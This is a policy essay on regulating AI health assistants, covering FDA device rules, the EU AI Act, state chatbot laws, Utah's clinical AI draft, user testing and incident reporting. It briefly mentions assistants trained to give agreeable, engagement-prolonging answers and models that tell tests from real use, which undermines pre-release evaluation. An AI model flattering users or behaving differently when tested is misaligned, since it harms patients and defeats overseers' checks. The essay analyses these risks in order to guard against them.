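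For AI assistants, such a duty would bind the provider. It would forbid the company from steering a user towards a pharmacy that pays it, using a confession of loneliness to sell a subscription, or training an assistant to prolong conversations the company knows are harming someone. An agent with a spending limit could not secretly favour sellers who pay its maker a commission. Such conflicts are plausible, since OpenAI launched a self-service advertising tool for US businesses in May 2026, according to PPC Land.

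Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from conduct that a loyal adviser would avoid. A vague promise of loyalty could also make companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stricter rules. The first point is somewhat weaker for OpenAI's main company, which the Florida Attorney General's Office identifies as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit, but users can't sue them for getting the balance wrong.

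It is also unclear what loyalty requires when a user's wishes and interests conflict. The man wants to stop feeling dizzy and would like permission to halve his tablet. An assistant that obeys him may injure him, but one that always overrides him takes over a decision that is his to make. Doctors explain the risks and let the patient decide, and an assistant could do much the same. Loyalty must also have limits when other people could be harmed, such as when a user wants help tracking a former partner.

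A narrow duty would avoid most of these difficulties. A ban on undisclosed payments and on training for engagement at the user's expense would be easier to apply than a general duty to act in everyone's best interests, but it would not cover ordinary errors. The man could complain of disloyalty if the assistant told him to halve his tablet because it had been trained to give agreeable answers that keep users coming back, but he would still have to prove negligence or a defect if it just got the dose wrong.

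## Licensing, safety regulation and independent checks

Governments use licences and safety rules to prevent harm, whereas lawsuits mostly begin after it has happened. An American doctor needs a state licence, which takes years of supervised training to get and which a medical board can revoke. The maker of a high-risk medical device has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective for a stated purpose. An unlicensed AI assistant can tell a man whether the tightness in his chest needs an ambulance, and it can do so without passing the FDA's check because its maker does not offer it for that purpose.

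Suppose the assistant tells him that his symptoms sound like reflux and can wait until morning, but he is having a heart attack. A rule or check could prevent that answer, detect it afterwards, or get it corrected before the next person asks.

### When software counts as a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A torch, for example, is a device if it is sold for examining throats but not if it is sold for camping.

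When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the FDA can look beyond such statements to how customers use a product, how the company designed it and how it reaches the public. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, and publishes figures on it. The essay also treats the lack of any barrier to such questions as evidence that OpenAI intends this use. This argument is weaker, since it would make a search engine a medical device too. But unlike a search engine, ChatGPT Health can read a user's medical records and then recommend when to see a doctor.

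#### The FDA's 2026 guidance

In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports medical decisions from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated January 29, explains how the agency reads that exclusion. Software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from an electrocardiogram.
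2. It works from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing that person's judgment.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

An assistant that advises the public fails the third condition. The FDA states in nonbinding guidance that software functions that make recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". It also says it will follow its existing policies, and under some of those it chooses not to enforce device rules against software it considers low-risk.

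The FDA's examples make the treatment of general assistants look odd. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider. Software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours stays under FDA oversight, even though a doctor reads the result. The FDA also warns that people over-rely on software more when they have to act urgently. The man with the tight chest has an urgent question and no medical training, but the FDA has not reviewed the product that answers him.

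The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA does not currently regulate general chatbots. A spokesperson for the US health department told it that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, but none that used generative AI, the kind that writes text. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* describes an apparent exception, UpDoc's diabetes software, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc says it is the first cleared software in which patients deal directly with a language model. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the department counts such products differently. Either way, UpDoc's software, which was openly offered for one disease, went through a review that general assistants do not go through.

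#### A discussion paper, and no decision yet

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes rating a function's risk on two scales, one for what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and one for what happens if someone relies on a wrong answer. Reassuring a man about chest pain would score fairly low on the first scale and very high on the second.

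The FDA also suggested a "competency assessment" loosely inspired by how doctors train and qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation that it works as intended. The agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards.

The FDA's discussion paper leaves open which functions count as devices, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For general assistants, this is the most important question. Formal policy may be years away, since the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance came several years later.

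### What the main laws require

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who enforces it | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Makers of products with a medical purpose | Depends on risk; can include review before sale and reports of injuries | FDA | In force, but not applied to general chatbots |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight | Mainly national authorities | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
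| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Documentation; for the most capable models, also evaluations and incident reports | The EU's AI Office | In force |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A suicide protocol, disclosure that the user is talking to AI, extra protection for minors | Injured users, through lawsuits | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois therapy law | Anyone who offers therapy | A licensed professional must provide it | State regulator | In force since August 2025 |
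| Utah mental health chatbot law | Suppliers of such chatbots | Disclosure and limits on advertising and data sharing | State consumer agency | In force since May 2025 |
| Utah clinical AI draft | Hospitals, clinicians and companies that control clinical AI | Clinician review, or a supervised agreement with the state | State agencies and courts | Draft without a bill number |

#### The EU AI Act

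The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose models. Their providers must document them, and providers of the most capable models must also assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The stricter rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's intended purpose, much as US device law does. The list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients, which is close to what the man wants from his assistant. But the list probably doesn't cover a general assistant unless its provider offers it for triage.

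Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. Huang (2026) objects in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the article never specifies the level at which oversight must work. Someone could approve each step an agent takes and still miss where the steps lead. Article 14 also fits home use badly, because the only person available to oversee the assistant is the one in pain, whereas a hospital can train a nurse to question a triage system.

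None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay does not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, but that duty would not help the man, who already knows he is asking one.

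#### State laws on companions and therapy

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so a general assistant could arguably qualify. Operators must keep and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law sets no comparable requirements for physical emergencies.

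Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own. Nevada bars companies from presenting their AI as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to identify themselves as AI and to label advertisements, and it restricts the sale and sharing of users' data, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*.

These laws apply much more clearly to a product sold as a therapist than to an assistant that people happen to confide in, so they leave out much of the actual use.

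In the first seven months of 2026, 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care, out of more than 280 bills, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) finds that the new laws limit clinical decisions by AI alone, restrict AI in therapy and target companion chatbots. Some of these laws may not last, because a presidential order of December 2025 authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

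### Utah's draft and the idea of licensing an AI

Utah's draft of November 24, 2026 deals more directly with AI that does a doctor's work. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of clinical AI:

- An *assistive* system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and a licensed provider decides what to do.
- A *directive* system carries out a clinical action under an approved written protocol before a provider has reviewed it.
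- An *integrated autonomous* system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

The last two could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement with the state, which involves regular audits. The draft also makes whoever controls such a system liable for malpractice, as a health care provider would be.

Its definition of "meaningful review" is more precise than anything in Article 14. A licensed provider must judge the specific output for the specific patient before the patient gets it, and must be able to change or reject it. Checking a sample of outputs, checking them afterwards or confirming only that the system ran does not count. The definition also excludes arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. It addresses approval fatigue by excluding review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

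It is unclear whether the draft would apply to a general assistant. The phrase "diagnoses without meaningful review", read broadly, covers an assistant that tells a man in Salt Lake City that he has reflux. Clinicians could not review every such answer. If each of the 300 million people a week who ask ChatGPT about health sent one question, and each review took two minutes, reviewing them would require 10 million hours a week, the work of 250,000 full-time staff. Under that reading, a company would need to send only risky cases to clinicians, sign an agreement with the state, or stop answering. The lawmakers have time to settle the question, because they are preparing the draft for the 2027 session and the state's AI office describes it as "not set in stone".

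#### What Utah's pilot has found

Utah already has such an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI helps renew existing prescriptions. In the current phase, a licensed practitioner authorises every renewal. Even so, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme in April, because a renewal requires someone to reassess the patient. The consumer group Public Citizen similarly pointed out in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a patient may have overdue laboratory tests, new side effects or a new drug that interacts with the old one.

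The early results are reassuring but limited. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, Doctronic gives the state case-by-case comparisons of its system's output with the clinicians' decisions, and the incidents so far have ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A clinician could catch each mistake during this period, so the results do not show what would happen to patients without that check.

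#### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, would have states license a new type of health care provider: companies that offer AI care. These companies would need coverage equivalent to malpractice insurance and the patient's informed consent, and patients would keep a right to human review. Licensing has an advantage over device review because a state could suspend the service if it went wrong, and patients could claim against the company's insurance.

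A general assistant could still fall outside these rules. A bill from the Iowa Legislature based on the same model defines "advisory AI" to include systems that make suggestions directly to a user, whom the company expects to review each one and decide whether to act on it. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues did this badly. A law that treats advice as safer because the user is supposed to check it relies on a skill that many users lack.

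Someone would also have to decide what standard an AI must meet to get a licence. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, has published an argument that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful test, because a model can do well on it and still invent facts or flatter patients.

### Checks that do not need a licence

#### Tests with real users

A company could test its assistant on ordinary people before each major release. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models did far better alone than with real users. The test should measure what people decide to do, because a user who misunderstands a correct answer may still not get help.

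Such a test need not be huge. Suppose that *n* people act out an emergency and none of them ends up wrongly reassured. The company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p* if

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 people, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses for each model on an academic budget.

The result would hold only for emergencies like those in the test, and for that version of the assistant. Companies update their models often, so they would have to repeat the test. There is also no agreed pass mark. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that develops voluntary standards, asked in Tanner's article whether 95% or 80% accuracy is good enough for a tool that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knows.

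Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that tests before release have become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Acted cases may also help with this problem, since messages from hundreds of different people, with typing errors and missing details, would probably be harder to recognise as a test than a neat written case.

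#### Third-party evaluation

Companies have an interest in passing their own tests, so it helps if outsiders choose the cases. Outside researchers found the missed asthma emergencies in ChatGPT Health and the missing parental alerts in ChatGPT, but only after both features had launched. A recent Northwestern Medicine study found that none of ten AI apps that check photos for skin cancer met benchmarks for accuracy, according to *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026).

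Before it approves a pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy consults outside reviewers, tries to make the product fail and asks for the company's own test cases, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

Outside testing of AI agents seems to be uncommon. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents that Huang cites, found that 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing. Some of the 25 agents' developers may have tested them without publishing the results, but users cannot tell an unpublished test from no test, so it gives them little reason to trust the product. The index covers many kinds of agents, and its figures are weak evidence of how often any of them would mishandle a medical question.

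Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is a voluntary attempt to fill this gap. Companies that follow it assess risks beforehand, limit what an agent may do, make humans accountable, add technical controls, test the agent and keep monitoring it. Huang thinks the framework still depends too much on identifying dangerous actions in advance. Restricting an agent's actions also does not control its advice, which is the more serious limit for the man with chest pain.

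#### Incident reports and published results

Incident reporting can catch faults too rare to show up in testing. US medical device makers must generally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that their product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Makers of general AI assistants have no such duty in the United States unless the FDA treats the assistant as a medical device.

Even patchy reporting can reveal a large, sudden rise in errors. Suppose an assistant wrongly reassures 10 people a week who are having heart attacks, and families or doctors report 2% of these cases. The regulator gets about one report every five weeks. If an update raises the number of cases to 200 a week, the regulator gets four reports a week, and somebody should notice within a month. If the update only raised it from 10 to 15, the increase would probably go unnoticed for a long time.

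Getting any reports at all is harder. A man who dies at home cannot report the advice he received, and his wife may not know that he asked for it. Emergency departments could ask patients or relatives whether they had consulted an AI first, and an assistant could ask the user the next day how they are. Both would cost little, but the second would miss the people who most needed help unless the company reviewed the conversation when a user didn't reply.

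Published results let outsiders compare products and notice when one gets worse. To be useful, they must include actual failure rates, not just percentage improvements like those OpenAI announced in May. US policy is moving away from disclosure for the tools that clinicians use. From December 28, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform, according to Nonalgorithmic.

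### Would any of this have helped the man?

The table shows how each arrangement would apply to the man whose assistant mistook a heart attack for reflux. The first three rows assume that the rules cover general assistants, although some currently do not and others may not.

| Arrangement | Prevent the answer? | Detect it? | Correct it for others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Possibly, if the review included lay users with emergencies | Yes, if the company learned of the harm | Yes, the FDA could seek a recall |
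| EU high-risk rules | Possibly, through risk management | Yes, if the company learned of the harm | Yes, authorities could order changes |
| Utah's draft | Yes, if a clinician reviewed the answer in time | Possibly, through audits | Yes, the state could end the agreement |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Unlikely | Only if the company learned of the harm | Possibly |
| SB 243 and limits on AI therapy | No | No | No |
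| Singapore's framework | Possibly, if tests covered advice | Possibly, through monitoring | Only if the company chose to |
| User tests before release | Yes, if the fault was common | No | Yes, before anyone relied on it |
| Third-party evaluation | Only if it came before release | Yes, if the fault recurred in tests | Only if the company acted on it |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes, if someone connected the harm with the advice | Only if someone acted on the reports |
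| Published results | No | Possibly, if outsiders compared versions | Only through public pressure |

Probably none of the laws in the table that now apply to general assistants would have prevented the answer. User tests are the most likely way to prevent a common fault, and they can be run without deciding whether an assistant is a device. Incident reports help most with faults the tests miss. Neither works unless someone can make the company fix the faults that are found, and this power is the main thing regulation adds to voluntary checks.

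If a rule requiring clinician review made the man wait forty minutes for an answer, the delay could do as much harm as the reassurance. An assistant under such a rule would have to tell him immediately to call an ambulance and hold only reassuring answers for review.

### The objection that strict rules push people to worse sources

Someone who cannot ask an assistant about chest pain may ask a forum instead, or ask nobody. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in December 2025 that regulating mental health chatbots as medical devices would harm Americans who are seeking help. In *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare*, Omaar (2026) writes that "avoiding AI is not the same as making it safe" and prefers supervised pilots like Utah's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026)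 that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools.

The objection has some merit, because many people turn to AI when care is slow or expensive. A state ban on AI therapy can also backfire. It may force out an app that therapists helped design and leave people using a general assistant that was never marketed as a therapist.

How much people lose without an AI assistant depends on what they would use instead. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who mostly used search engines and health websites did at least as well as those who used assistants. Newer assistants may well be better than those sources, and the comparison does not cover people who would otherwise have sought no advice.

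It also matters how many people leave. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in 10% of emergencies, a strict rule halves this to 5%, and a share *s* of users switch to a source that fails in 20%. The overall rate under the rule is

5(1 − *s*) + 20*s* = 5 + 15*s* percent,

which is below the original 10% as long as fewer than a third of users leave. A rule that forbids assistants to discuss symptoms could easily drive away more than that. A rule that makes companies test how their assistants handle emergencies, and report the failures, would give users hardly any reason to go elsewhere.
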